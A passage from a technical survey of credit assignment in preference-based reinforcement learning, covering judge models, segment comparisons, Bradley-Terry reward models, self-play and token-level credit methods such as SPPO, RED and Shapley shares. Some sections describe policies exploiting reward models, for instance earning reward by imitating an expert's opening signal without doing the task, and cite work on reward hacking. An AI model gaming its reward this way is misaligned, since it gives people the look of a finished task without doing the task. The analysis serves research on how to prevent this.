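The low overall accuracy is partly due to the reward function. When one of two landers crashed, both judges ranked the pair correctly almost every time. Their accuracy fell to 62–66% when one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was standing still on the ground, and the simulator did not give the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges were instructed to look for a lander at rest on the pad, so their answers were reasonable.

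To test judges during training, Yu created LunarLeft, a version of the task in which the lander must finish on the left half of the pad. The standard reward does not include this requirement. Flash-Lite received a plain-language description of it and ranked the running episodes every 20 steps.

| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | On the left, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, PPO | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
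| Reward that includes the requirement, PPO | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Program's comparisons, every 20 steps | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language model, first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Language model, fuller descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Before training, the judge chose the correct side in 98% of test pairs. But an untrained lander nearly always crashes, and the first descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a violent impact. Adding these details raised its accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but its accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed at chance. Such errors may not push the policy in a wrong direction, but the policy has little correct signal to learn from when most comparisons are between nearly equal failures.

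All five pilot runs learned to stay on the left, which shows that a judge can convey a requirement missing from the reward. The pilot did not produce a good lander, however. Time ran out in 43% of episodes, and the landing rate was 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±32 points.

### What the judge needs to see

Lang and colleagues object to feedback on intermediate actions because a rater cannot see what will follow. Their objection applies to labels given when the action is taken and to comparisons of unfinished conversations.

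The objection does not apply to Yu's labels, because the prompt specifies that each description runs from one moment to the end of the episode, and the judge decides which stretch went better, not whether an action was good. The learner has to infer an action's value by averaging over many continuations.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) change the labels for chatbots in a similar way. They observe that raters who see only the conversation so far may choose a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning over a clarifying question. A question about football, for instance, might concern either of two sports. Their method simulates one user for each meaning, lets each user answer the clarifying question, and has the chatbot reply again. The label depends on how many users end up with the answer they wanted, and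 ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Compared with training on standard labels, this raised F1, a score that penalises both missing and wrong answers, by 4 to 5% for three base models.

*RLHS* (2025) applies the same principle to advice. The evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the user's decision before giving feedback. Asking how satisfied users are immediately after the advice could teach a chatbot to make them too optimistic about the choice they are about to make.

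In *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), the learner picks a random turn, samples two replies to the same conversation, and lets the current policy finish both. A reward model scores each whole conversation, and the learner adjusts the relative probabilities of the two replies to match the difference between the scores. Like the rollouts described earlier, this requires returning to the chosen turn.

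Lang and colleagues found in their teaching experiment that seeing the continuation doesn't guarantee better training. Zhang and colleagues' task is easier in this respect, because it adds only one exchange and each simulated user has a known correct answer. The disappointing result in the teaching experiment has two possible causes, outdated labels and the neglect of alternative paths. Yu's method avoids the first by collecting new labels at every update. It only partly avoids the second, because the opponents may have taken alternative paths but the judge disregards how each episode reached its current state.

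### Comparing short segments

It takes less work to show the judge a short segment of each episode instead of everything up to the end. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare video clips of one to two seconds, usually from different starting states, and fitted a reward model to the answers. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. With 700 judgements, simulated robots nearly matched those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and 900 were enough to teach one robot to do backflips.

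Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame, and single frames worked much worse than clips. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. With human feedback, the policy never got past the first level of the game Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses segment preferences without a reward model. It cuts episodes into segments of L steps, pairs them at random, and asks several raters to compare each pair. The share of votes for a segment estimates how much better it was than the other. Every action in the segment receives this estimate as its credit, so the method narrows credit assignment from a whole episode to L steps but doesn't distinguish between actions within a segment.

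Assmus and colleagues assume that the rater adds the rewards seen in a segment to an estimate of the reward that would follow if the current policy continued, since counting only the rewards within the segment would miss delayed effects. Given two robots at the same average distance from a goal, such a rater prefers the one moving towards it. If these estimates are accurate, and segments start from states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, the gradient from segments equals the gradient from complete episodes up to a constant factor. This is because an action's value stays the same when the rater's estimate replaces the missing part of the episode.

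This partly revives the objection of Lang and colleagues, because the rater again has to guess what follows. Assmus and colleagues include the resulting error in their bound on how far the learner's estimate of the policy's value can be off:

(1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν.

Here N is the number of timesteps the raters watch, ν is the largest error in their guesses about the future, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term grows with L because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. The second term shrinks because discounting reduces the weight of the guess. It shrinks slowly at γ = 0.99, where the guess keeps 96% of its weight for 5-step segments and 61% for 50-step segments. On HalfCheetah, the best segment length increased with the number of timesteps shown to the judge, as the bound predicts.

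Assmus and colleagues also compared their segment method with three methods that use whole episodes. They used three simulated robots and ran each setting 100 times. As episodes grew longer, the whole-episode methods mostly did worse, while the segment method held steady or improved. For each robot, at least one segment length beat every other method at the longest episode length.

These results are weak evidence of how the method would work with human raters, because the simulated judge used the actual reward from the rest of the episode instead of estimating it. The count of timesteps shown to the judge does not include those remaining steps. Each pair also received 50 votes. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, 100 updates would require about 11 million votes, or about 12,500 hours at four seconds each.

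In a second experiment, Assmus and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text, treating each sentence as a segment. The method did about as well as P3O, one of the whole-response methods, on texts of 64 tokens. On texts of 256 tokens, it reduced toxicity faster than it had at 64, while P3O became slower. A sentence can be toxic regardless of what comes after it, so this task suits segment labels much better than a sale or a lesson would.

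## What does a learned reward model add, and what does it distort?

Comparing episodes from many timesteps improves credit assignment but requires many more judgements. A reward model derives per-step credit from whole-episode preferences alone. This assumes that the judge's choices reflect a reward for every timestep, summed over the episode. Training finds the rewards that best explain the choices observed so far.

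### Fitting a sum of rewards

Most methods apply the Bradley-Terry model to the two totals. In a form equivalent to the one that Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give, the probability that episode x beats episode y is

Pr(x beats y) = σ( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ r(s′ₜ, a′ₜ) ).

The first sum runs over the timesteps of x and the second over those of y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns their difference into a probability. Training minimises −log Pr(winner beats loser), averaged over the comparisons.

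A single comparison raises the reward of every action in the winning episode by the same amount and lowers the reward of every action in the losing one, so on its own it splits credit equally. Credit becomes uneven because the same actions appear in other comparisons. These are the six comparisons in the two-step task.

| Result | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| AC beats AD | C | D |
| AC beats BC | A | B |
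| AC beats BD | A and C | B and D |
| AD beats BC | A and D | B and C |
| AD beats BD | A | B |
| BC beats BD | C | D |

An action that appears in both episodes of a comparison cancels out. If all rewards start at zero, the six comparisons have equal weight in the first update. Four of them raise A's reward, while three raise C's and one lowers it. A therefore gets twice as much credit as C, which matches the ratio of the exact advantages, although no judge compared single actions. A neural network also generalises across similar states and actions, which extends the method to episodes that never repeat exactly.

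Only a judge's inconsistencies reveal the size of a gap. Suppose the judge errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, preferring A to B 95% of the time and C to D 73% of the time when the other step is equal. With enough comparisons, the fitted lead of A over B is then 3 and that of C over D is 1, matching the hidden points. If the judge never errs, doubling all the rewards always brings the predicted probabilities closer to 1 and lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, the best fit keeps the right order but has leads of 1.14 and 0.59, because the scale now reflects the error rate.

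### Dense feedback, less noise and old data

With a reward at every timestep, reward-to-go works again, so the first choice no longer adds noise to the credit for the second.

A reward model also averages over all the judgements it has trained on. In self-play without a model, an episode's win rate depends only on the few comparisons involving it, so a wrong label directly changes its reward. Swamy and colleagues cite this lack of averaging when explaining why self-play did worse than a reward model on some control tasks with randomly flipped labels.

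Old comparisons stay useful too. A win rate goes out of date when the opponents improve, but a judgement that x is better than y still holds. The reward-model baseline of Swamy and colleagues trained on pairs from the replay buffer and used the latest model to rescore stored timesteps before each policy update. This worked better than keeping the scores from when the timesteps entered the buffer. By their count, the baseline still made 2.5 million calls to the judge, compared with one million for self-play, though they tuned neither method to reduce the number of calls.

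### What the comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the totals, and many different rewards add up to the same totals. All three reward functions below give AC 3 points, AD 2, BC 1 and BD 0.

| Reward function | A | B | C after A | D after A | C after B | D after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit where it arises | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant moved between steps | 12 | 10 | −9 | −10 | −9 | −10 |
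| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is harmless because it adds 10 to both options at step 1 and subtracts 10 from both at step 2, which doesn't change how the options compare or which policy is optimal.

When episodes can end early, adding a constant to the reward at every timestep can change which behaviour is best. In a walking task where a fall ends the episode, a bonus of 1 per step rewards staying upright, while a penalty of 1 per step can make falling over worthwhile. The judge's preferences can determine the constant only if some comparisons are between episodes of different lengths, because the constant adds the same total to clips of equal length.

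The undetermined scale of the learned reward matters when the policy also gets a bonus for randomness. With the bonus of 0.25 used earlier, doubling the reward gap between C and D from 0.5 to 1 raises the share of C from 88% to 98%. If the judge never errs, the gap depends on when the reward model stopped training.

The reward in the last row of the table is the worst for credit assignment. It explains every preference but still comes entirely after the last action, so it helps the learner no more than the original end-of-episode preferences did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* when they fitted rewards for teams of simulated agents. The learned rewards were "sparse and spiky" and tended to concentrate at a few timesteps.

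Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a robot arm that had to close a box. Their standard reward model gave almost the same reward to every timestep in a segment, while the true reward varied strongly. They attribute this to the loss, which pushes two segments' total rewards apart less strongly as the preferred one's lead grows. They overstate this slightly by saying that the push stops once the preferred segment scores higher, since it never reaches zero. It is proportional to 0.5 when the totals are equal, 0.27 when the preferred segment leads by 1 and 0.007 when it leads by 5. In a 50-step segment, a lead of 0.1 per step adds up to 5. A reward that is nearly constant within each segment can therefore fit the labels almost perfectly, and the model then has little incentive to find the moment that decided the outcome.

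The two groups chose opposite remedies. Zhang and colleagues spread the credit out by penalising the squared difference between rewards at neighbouring timesteps. This improved the final policy in two of their four games and made little difference or did slight harm in the other two. Gao and colleagues concentrate the credit. They take one expert demonstration, measure how close each timestep in a labelled segment is to its nearest match in the demonstration, and give close matches more weight in the sum of rewards. With 100 labels, the success rate for closing the box rose from 2% to 47%. But the demonstration provides extra information about single timesteps, so the gain does not come from interpreting the preferences better.

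Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) conclude in *PAWS* that a reward model trained on summed scores should be used only on sums. Their method adds up the model's scores over a recorded segment, then trains the policy to imitate all the segment's actions with a weight that grows exponentially with the total. Across ten robot-arm tasks with 500 preferences, this succeeded 78% of the time. Weighting each action by its own score from the same kind of model succeeded 63% or 67% of the time, depending on the network. When they kept the model but shortened the segments used for the policy update from 64 steps to 8, success fell to 64%.

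This fix gives every action in a segment the same credit, which is what a reward model was supposed to improve on. It suited Taranovic and colleagues' data because each segment came from one of four policies of different quality. Good actions therefore mostly occurred alongside other good actions, and a segment's total was a reliable guide to the quality of each action in it. They acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if quality varied from one action to the next. They also worked with a fixed dataset, whereas a learner that keeps collecting episodes can find out that a high-scoring action doesn't lead to a good outcome.

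Another way to narrow the choice is to build the reward out of probabilities. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains a second language model on preferences between whole runs of an agent. The reward for an action is how much more probable it is under the second model than under the old policy. The training loss is a version of DPO, so it still depends on sums over the run. But the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so one action's probability can rise only if the probability of others in the same state falls.

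In the two-step task, this rules out both the second and the third row of the table. If A and B had equal rewards, AD could beat BC only if D after A had a higher reward than C after B. But D is the worse option after A, so its probability must have fallen and its reward is negative, while C is the better option after B, so its reward is positive. The model therefore has to give A a higher reward than B. This isn't guaranteed for a real language model with limited data, which may still rely on the wrong details of a run.

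Accuracy on held-out pairs cannot show which timesteps deserve credit, since every row of the table would score equally well. Checking this requires labels for individual steps. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports such a check in dialogue, where learned rewards agreed well with human labels on 32 best and 32 worst turns.

### Preferences that depend on history

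A reward r(s, a) is Markovian, so it can't score the same action in the same state differently depending on what came before. Suppose the judge in the two-step task values consistency and prefers AC and BD to AD and BC. Fitting the preference for AC over AD requires a higher reward for C than for D, but fitting the preference for BD over BC requires the reverse. The best compromise gives all four actions the same reward, so the policy learns nothing.

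Self-play assigns credit correctly in this case. Against a uniform policy, AC and BD have net win rates of 0.5, while AD and BC have −0.5, so C earns positive credit after A and negative credit after B. The policy can use this credit only if it conditions its second choice on its first.

The reward model's input must also include the first choice. The model can then reward C after A and D after B, and the Bradley-Terry formula itself causes no problem. But the extra input also makes the third row of the earlier table possible, because a model that receives the whole history can leave all the credit until the end. The Preference Transformer, for example, processes an entire segment before it assigns rewards. Gao and colleagues found that its rewards varied more over time than those of a plain network but were still far from the true ones.

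*RLAF* (2025) studies tasks whose goals depend on the order of events. An automaton, a simple machine that tracks which stage a task has reached, produces the preferences, and a reward learned from these preferences trains the policy. The trained policy is provably within a chosen margin of the best policy if the preferences are consistent, exploration is sufficient and the reward function is expressive enough. The Markovian reward in the example fails the last condition.

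Swamy and colleagues tested a Markovian reward model on the task that limits reward in the last quarter of the episode. It often failed to learn to collect a lot of reward early and hold back later, while self-play learned this consistently. The misfit can also be visible before any policy training. Yu found that per-step rewards explained at least 99% of comparisons on two walking tasks but only about 70% on LunarLander, and recommends checking this figure before relying on a reward model. A low figure is a clear warning, but for the reasons given above, a high one is little evidence of which steps received the credit.

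### Preferences that form a cycle

More history does not help when preferences are cyclic. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the scores would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. Swamy and colleagues use the earlier three-option example to prove that reward-based training can miss the minimax winner. In the table, the win rate is against a uniform policy, and the fitted score comes from a Bradley-Terry model trained on equally many comparisons of each pair.

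| Option | against a | against b | against c | Win rate | Fitted score | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.42 | 5/12 |
| b | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 5/12 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The minimax winner breaks even against every option. For example, against an opponent who always plays a, it loses 0.4 × 5/12 from playing b and gains 1 × 1/6 from playing c, and these cancel. A policy that maximises the fitted score always plays b, so an opponent who always plays a beats it by 0.4.

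A penalty for leaving the reference policy reduces this problem but does not fix it. With a uniform reference, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. For any β, b is then more likely than c, and c is more likely than a. The minimax winner instead plays a as often as b, and c least often.

The published proof uses a simpler fitted reward of 0 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. This correctly ranks b first but ties a and c, whereas an actual fit ranks the options by total wins, in the order b, c, a. The conclusion still holds, because the simplified reward makes the policy play a and c equally often, while the minimax winner plays a 2.5 times as often as c. Swamy and colleagues also prove that DPO, which makes the same assumption, never selects the minimax winner in this example.

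### Regret instead of reward

People may judge how well someone acted in the circumstances, rather than the rewards collected in each episode, as assumed so far. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) distinguishes the partial-return model, in which the judge compares summed rewards, from the regret model, in which the judge tends to prefer the behaviour with less total regret. The regret of an action is the best value achievable from the current state minus the value after taking that action. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices between short segments better than summed reward did.

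In the earlier task, a good position offers 10 or 9 points and a bad position offers 2 or 1. One clip shows a player in the good position taking 9, and another shows a player in the bad position taking 2. The partial-return model predicts that the judge prefers the first clip. The regret model predicts that the judge prefers the second, because that player took the best option available while the other gave up a point.

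A summed-reward model fitted to labels of this kind learns advantages with respect to the best policy. If the fit is accurate, the best policy still has the highest total when these advantages are used as rewards, because no action has an advantage above zero and the best policy scores exactly zero at every step. The unknown constant can still cause trouble when episodes end early.

The opposite mistake, treating true rewards as advantages, is worse because the learner picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later consequences. Taranovic and colleagues treat the fitted numbers as advantages. This is correct in their simulations because the labels come from an expert policy's action probabilities, which reflect advantages.

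For complete episodes, the disagreement mostly disappears. In a task without chance events, the regrets along an episode add up to the best possible return minus the return achieved, so two episodes from the same start rank the same way under either model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole episodes partly for this reason, even though doing so makes credit assignment harder.

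When outcomes depend on luck, judges who compare points and judges who compare regret disagree again. A gamble with a 0.4 probability of winning 3 points is worth 1.2 points on average, more than a safe point. When the gamble fails, a judge who compares points prefers the safe episode, while a judge who compares regret prefers the failed gamble. Self-play doesn't need to assume which kind of judge it has, but it will learn different behaviour from each.

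### When the policy exploits the model

A reward model that is right on average can still be badly wrong about the behaviour a policy learns, because training selects for high scores. If a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 scores 100 equally good episodes, it overrates the highest-scoring one by about 2.5 on average, and choosing that episode gains nothing. Searching through more episodes increases the expected error.

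The errors are usually systematic. Zhang and colleagues note that expert teams often begin with a fixed routine, such as a signal between partners. A reward model can tell experts from beginners by this routine alone, so a policy could earn reward by giving the signal without doing the task. To limit such errors, they add a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, the average return was 0 without the penalty and 239 with it. However, the learner used a fixed dataset, so some of the failure without the penalty may come from errors in its estimates of future reward.

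Even a tiny error in a reward model can matter when people disagree. Swamy and colleagues note that if half the judges prefer one option and half the other, a reward model that slightly favours the first leads an unrestrained policy to choose it every time. With exact win rates, neither option has an advantage, so self-play doesn't change the policy's mixture of the two. It also wouldn't return an uneven mixture to an even split, because any mixture of two tied options is a minimax winner.

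### Refitting the model

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes limits exploitation of the reward model, because the judge sees the behaviour that the model overrates. When Swamy and colleagues froze their reward model partway through training, performance consistently declined.

Frequent refitting also brings a reward model closer to self-play. Suppose both sides of every comparison come from the current policy π, and the model can give each option x any score r(x). At the best fit, the predicted win rate of each option equals its observed win rate W(x):

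Σ π(y) · tanh((r(x) − r(y))/2) = W(x),

where the sum runs over all options y, and tanh(z/2) is the Bradley-Terry probability rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The left side increases with r(x), so the scores rank the options in the same order as their win rates. When the scores are close together, tanh(z/2) is nearly z/2, and r(x) is about 2W(x) plus a constant. In the cyclic example, the fitted scores of −0.42, 0 and 0.42 are indeed close to twice the win rates. A small policy update on these scores, followed by a new fit, is nearly a step of self-play.

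Real reward models fall short of this in two ways. A sum of per-step rewards can't represent every possible way of scoring episodes, and the training data usually include comparisons from older policies. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the second difference may be the only one left when updates are frequent, but it still seems to matter. In their tests with three options whose preferences form a cycle, the policy trained on a continually updated reward model typically ended up choosing a single option, while self-play came very close to the minimax winner.

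### Learning to compare instead of to score

A pairwise preference model keeps some of the benefits without assuming that a score exists. It takes two complete episodes as input and predicts P(x, y) directly. Training minimises

−log( (P̂(winner, loser) + 1)/2 ),

where P̂ is the model's prediction. Self-play then uses P̂ in place of the judge. Such a model can represent a cycle, because nothing forces P̂(a, c) to follow from P̂(a, b) and P̂(b, c), and it can represent preferences that depend on history, because it reads whole episodes. It still averages out noise in the labels and learns from old comparisons.

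A preference model lacks the dense feedback. It outputs one number for a pair of episodes, so the learner again needs some way to assign credit, such as an equal split or a critic. That is why Lang and colleagues combined a preference model with a critic in their dialogue experiments. A preference model also takes more computation. Scoring eight responses takes eight runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 28 runs of a preference model, or 56 if each pair is shown in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first.

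Swamy and colleagues describe this combination but did not test it on a fixed dataset. They suggest that a preference model updated during training might close the gap they saw with noisy labels. Like a reward model, it would need those updates because a policy can learn to produce episodes that the model wrongly prefers.

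## How is one preference spread over the tokens of a response?

A preference model judges complete responses, which may contain hundreds of tokens. Most self-play methods for language models treat each response as a single action instead of dividing the result among its tokens. This is reasonable because nothing outside the model affects the response between the first token and the last. But the model still chooses one token at a time, so training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens.

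### One coefficient for the whole response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, a self-play method that needs neither a critic nor PPO. In each round, the current model πₜ writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares them. This gives P̂(y), the estimated probability that response y beats a response from πₜ. The next model π is trained to minimise

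( log( π(y|x) / πₜ(y|x) ) − η( P̂(y) − 1/2 ) )²,

averaged over prompts x and responses y. The log ratio measures how much more probable the response has become, and η sets the size of the change. A response that wins half the time keeps its probability, while one that always wins should become e^(η/2) times as likely. If P̂ were exact and a normalising constant replaced the 1/2, the solution would be the Hedge update described earlier, applied to whole responses.

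The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. A gradient step on this loss is therefore proportional to

2[ η(P̂(y) − 1/2) − log( π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x) ) ] · Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎),

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before token i. The bracket is the same for every token. At the start of a round the log ratio is zero, and the coefficient is η times the response's win rate on the scale from −1 to 1. It shrinks as training proceeds and reaches zero when the response as a whole hits its target.

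By the chain rule, the same is true of any loss that depends on the policy only through the probabilities of whole responses. Wu, Sun and colleagues describe two other such methods. When REBEL uses preferences, it fits the difference in log ratio between two responses to their difference in win rate. Direct Nash Optimization fits the same difference in log ratio with a cross-entropy loss, although its practical version uses DPO instead.

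These pairwise losses give every token of one response a coefficient c and every token of the other −c. If both responses start with the same words, the contributions cancel on those words, so credit begins at the first difference. Comparing AC with AD, for example, gives A no net credit and gives C and D opposite credit. But two long responses to the same prompt often diverge within a few words, and all later tokens within each response still share one coefficient.

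GRPO can also use win rates or ranks within a group in place of scores. If a judge ranks four responses consistently, their win rates are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Ranks contain the same information, because the response in place k out of n has a win rate of (n + 1 − 2k)/(n − 1). After GRPO's usual scaling, the four advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and each applies to every token of its response. A knockout tournament needs only 7 comparisons for eight responses, against 28 for all pairs, but it produces a coarser ranking. All of these choices affect how accurately the learner scores a response, while the division among tokens stays equal. (GRPO does stop updating tokens whose probability has already moved too far, but that depends on the movement and has nothing to do with how much a token helped.)

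### Equal coefficients, unequal results

Wu, Sun and colleagues argue that SPPO nevertheless "secretly" leads towards the best policy at the level of tokens. The two-step task shows how this can be true. With a uniform policy and η = 1, the exact update raises the probability of A from 50% to 62% and that of C from 50% to 56%. The log ratios are 0.22 for A and 0.12 for C, so A gets nearly twice as much credit. The credit differs because the probabilities of whole responses determine the probability of every token in every context. The probability of A, for instance, is the sum of those of AC and AD.

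The argument requires the learner to fit all the responses, but a real prompt has far more possible responses than the learner can sample. For AC alone, the loss constrains only the sum of the two log ratios, so raising A by itself would satisfy it just as well. Like the lemma behind the equal split, the argument shows only where training should end up. The updates along the way remain noisy, and an update on AD still makes D more likely.

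SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points, to 28.5%. It used 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. SPPO also beat repeated rounds of DPO on several other benchmarks. But both methods give every token of a response the same coefficient, so this comparison doesn't test whether dividing the credit unequally would help.

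### Scoring the response as it grows

To divide credit unequally, a learner needs information about parts of a response. RED, a reward redistribution method from 2024, gets it by giving a reward model the unfinished text. The reward for token t is the change in score when that token arrives:

rₜ = R(x, y₍≤ₜ₎) − R(x, y₍<ₜ₎).

When these rewards are added up, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the score of the complete response minus the score of an empty one. The total therefore differs from the original score, but by the same amount for every response to a prompt, so which response is best doesn't change.

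By the same cancellation, the reward-to-go from token t is the final score minus the score of the text before token t. The second term is a baseline that depends only on earlier text, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update, however inaccurate the intermediate scores are.

The table applies this to C in the two-step task, using the win rate as the final score. Each row assumes different scores for the unfinished episodes.

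| Score of A alone | Score of B alone | Credit for C after A | Credit for C after B | Mean credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |

Accurate intermediate scores remove all the noise from the first choice, useless ones leave it unchanged, and misleading ones double it. Misleading scores are a real risk because reward models normally learn from complete responses and may score half a sentence erratically. Intermediate scores also leave the mean update unchanged only if the learner adds up all later rewards without discounting. If the learner relies on a critic that has not yet adjusted to these scores, errors in the scores can bias the update.

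### Log-probability ratios

RTO (Reinforced Token Optimization) takes its token rewards from a language model trained with DPO. Each token's reward is the log of the ratio of its probability under the DPO model to its probability under the reference model. PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

The derivation that Wu, Sun and colleagues restate for SPPO explains why this is a sensible choice. Suppose π* is the best policy for a reward that arrives at the end, with a penalty of strength 1/η for leaving the reference. Then for each token a in state s,

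(1/η) · log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the text after adding the token, and V* is a value function that takes the penalty into account. These rewards are again differences between successive scores. In the two-step task, with the win rate as the reward, a uniform reference and η = 0.5, A receives 0.44 and C after A receives 0.23. They add up to 0.67, which is the win rate of 0.75 minus the starting value of 0.08. With smaller η, the rewards approach the ordinary advantages of 0.5 and 0.25.

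This depends on the DPO model being π*. The log ratios of any other model add up to that model's own implied score, which may rank the responses differently from the judge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *S2T-RLHF*, that RTO inherits the limitations of DPO's assumptions about preferences. RTO's sum therefore comes with a weaker guarantee than RED's, which always comes from the reward model that scores the complete response.

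### What potential-based shaping adds

Both methods are close relatives of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and the learner receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is zero once the episode has ended. The extra rewards cancel along the episode except for the starting potential. This lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the advantages don't change.

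That guarantee is stronger than preserving the sum, which keeps the best policy the same but can still shrink or erase the credit for a particular choice.

For a language model, the two guarantees coincide if each token's reward depends only on the text up to and including that token, assuming no discounting and shares that add up to the score. If Φ for an unfinished response is the total reward given so far, every reward before the last is a change in Φ, and the last token receives the rest of the score. This is equivalent to applying shaping to a reward at the end. The equal split fails the condition because the first token's reward depends on how the response turns out, which is why it scales down later credit when combined with reward-to-go.

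Comparisons between complete responses don't determine the rewards for single tokens, so choosing a potential requires other information, such as a reward model's scores for unfinished responses.

### Shapley values

SCAR (2025) divides the reward model's score by the Shapley value. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in a random order, each in its proper position, and recording how much each one changes the score. A token's share is its average change over all orders:

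φᵢ = average over orders of [ R(tokens before i in the order, plus i) − R(tokens before i in the order) ].

In every order, the changes add up to the score of the full response minus the score of an empty one, so the shares do too. Unlike RED, which adds tokens only from left to right, the Shapley value accounts for how a token affects the meaning of later words.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a plant is dangerous, and the correct answer is "not toxic". A reward model gives that answer 2 points and "not safe" −2 points. It scores the single words "not" at 0, "toxic" at −2 and "safe" at 2, and the empty text at 0. In "not toxic", adding "not" changes the score by 0 if it is added first and by 4 if "toxic" is already there, so its share is the average, 2. Adding "toxic" changes the score by −2 if it is added first and by 2 if "not" is already there, so its share is 0.

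| Response | Score | RED: "not" | RED: second word | Shapley: "not" | Shapley: second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not toxic | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| not safe | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The Shapley shares fairly explain the finished answers, since "not" reverses the meaning of the second word in both, but they are a poor guide for learning. Once the model has written "not", it needs to learn that "toxic" is better than "safe", but reward-to-go gives both words a credit of 0, while RED gives them 2 and −2. Both methods preserve the sum, but the Shapley share of "not" depends on a word the model has not yet chosen, so reward-to-go attributes the effect of the second choice to the first.

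Giving each token the sum of all the shares would avoid the error, but every token in a response would then have the same coefficient again. The example is extreme because the two words interact strongly. When tokens contribute independently, Shapley shares and left-to-right differences are the same.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A response of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and each has to be scored. Any practical version therefore has to approximate the shares or work with longer spans of text. Many of the subsets are also ungrammatical fragments unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

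### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues argue that token-level credit can be too fine-grained. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token often has no meaning on its own. Their method, S2T-RLHF, therefore first divides the score among sentences, then refines it within each sentence.

1. Make up to three variants of each sentence by deleting one word, and measure how much each deletion changes the reward model's score and the sentence's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning).
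2. Fit an influence vector for each sentence that predicts the change in score from the change in embedding.
3. Combine the influence vectors through a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing joint gains, to get a non-negative share ωₛ for each sentence s. The shares add up to 1.
4. Within each sentence, let a small neural network assign non-negative weights c that also add up to 1.

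A token's weight is w = ωₛ · c, and its reward is w times the response's score. Chen and colleagues prove that the token rewards add up to the response's score.

But the training code works differently, as their appendix explains. It never gives PPO the separate rewards. It computes one advantage A for the whole response and multiplies it by a factor for each token:

Aₜ = A · [ (1 − λ) + λ · clip(wₜ/w̄) ],

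where w̄ is the average weight in the response, λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clip limits extreme values. Take a response with a 10-token and a 30-token sentence that have equal shares, spread evenly within each sentence. With λ = 0.5 and no clipping, the factors are 1.5 and 0.83, and they average 1. If the clip limits wₜ/w̄ to 1.5, the first factor falls to 1.25 and the average to 0.94. So the proof about sums does not describe the actual update, which preserves the average only when nothing is clipped.

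The factors can't be negative either. If the influence vectors are at right angles to each other, the bargaining formula gives each sentence a share proportional to the length of its vector. A sentence that lowers the score then gets the same share as one that raises it by the same amount, and training reinforces both when the response as a whole does well.

The token network learns from the same loss as the policy, so it has no direct information about which tokens mattered. If gradients reach it through the loss as Chen and colleagues write it, the easiest way to reduce the loss on a good response is to move weight onto tokens that were already probable, which are often the least informative.

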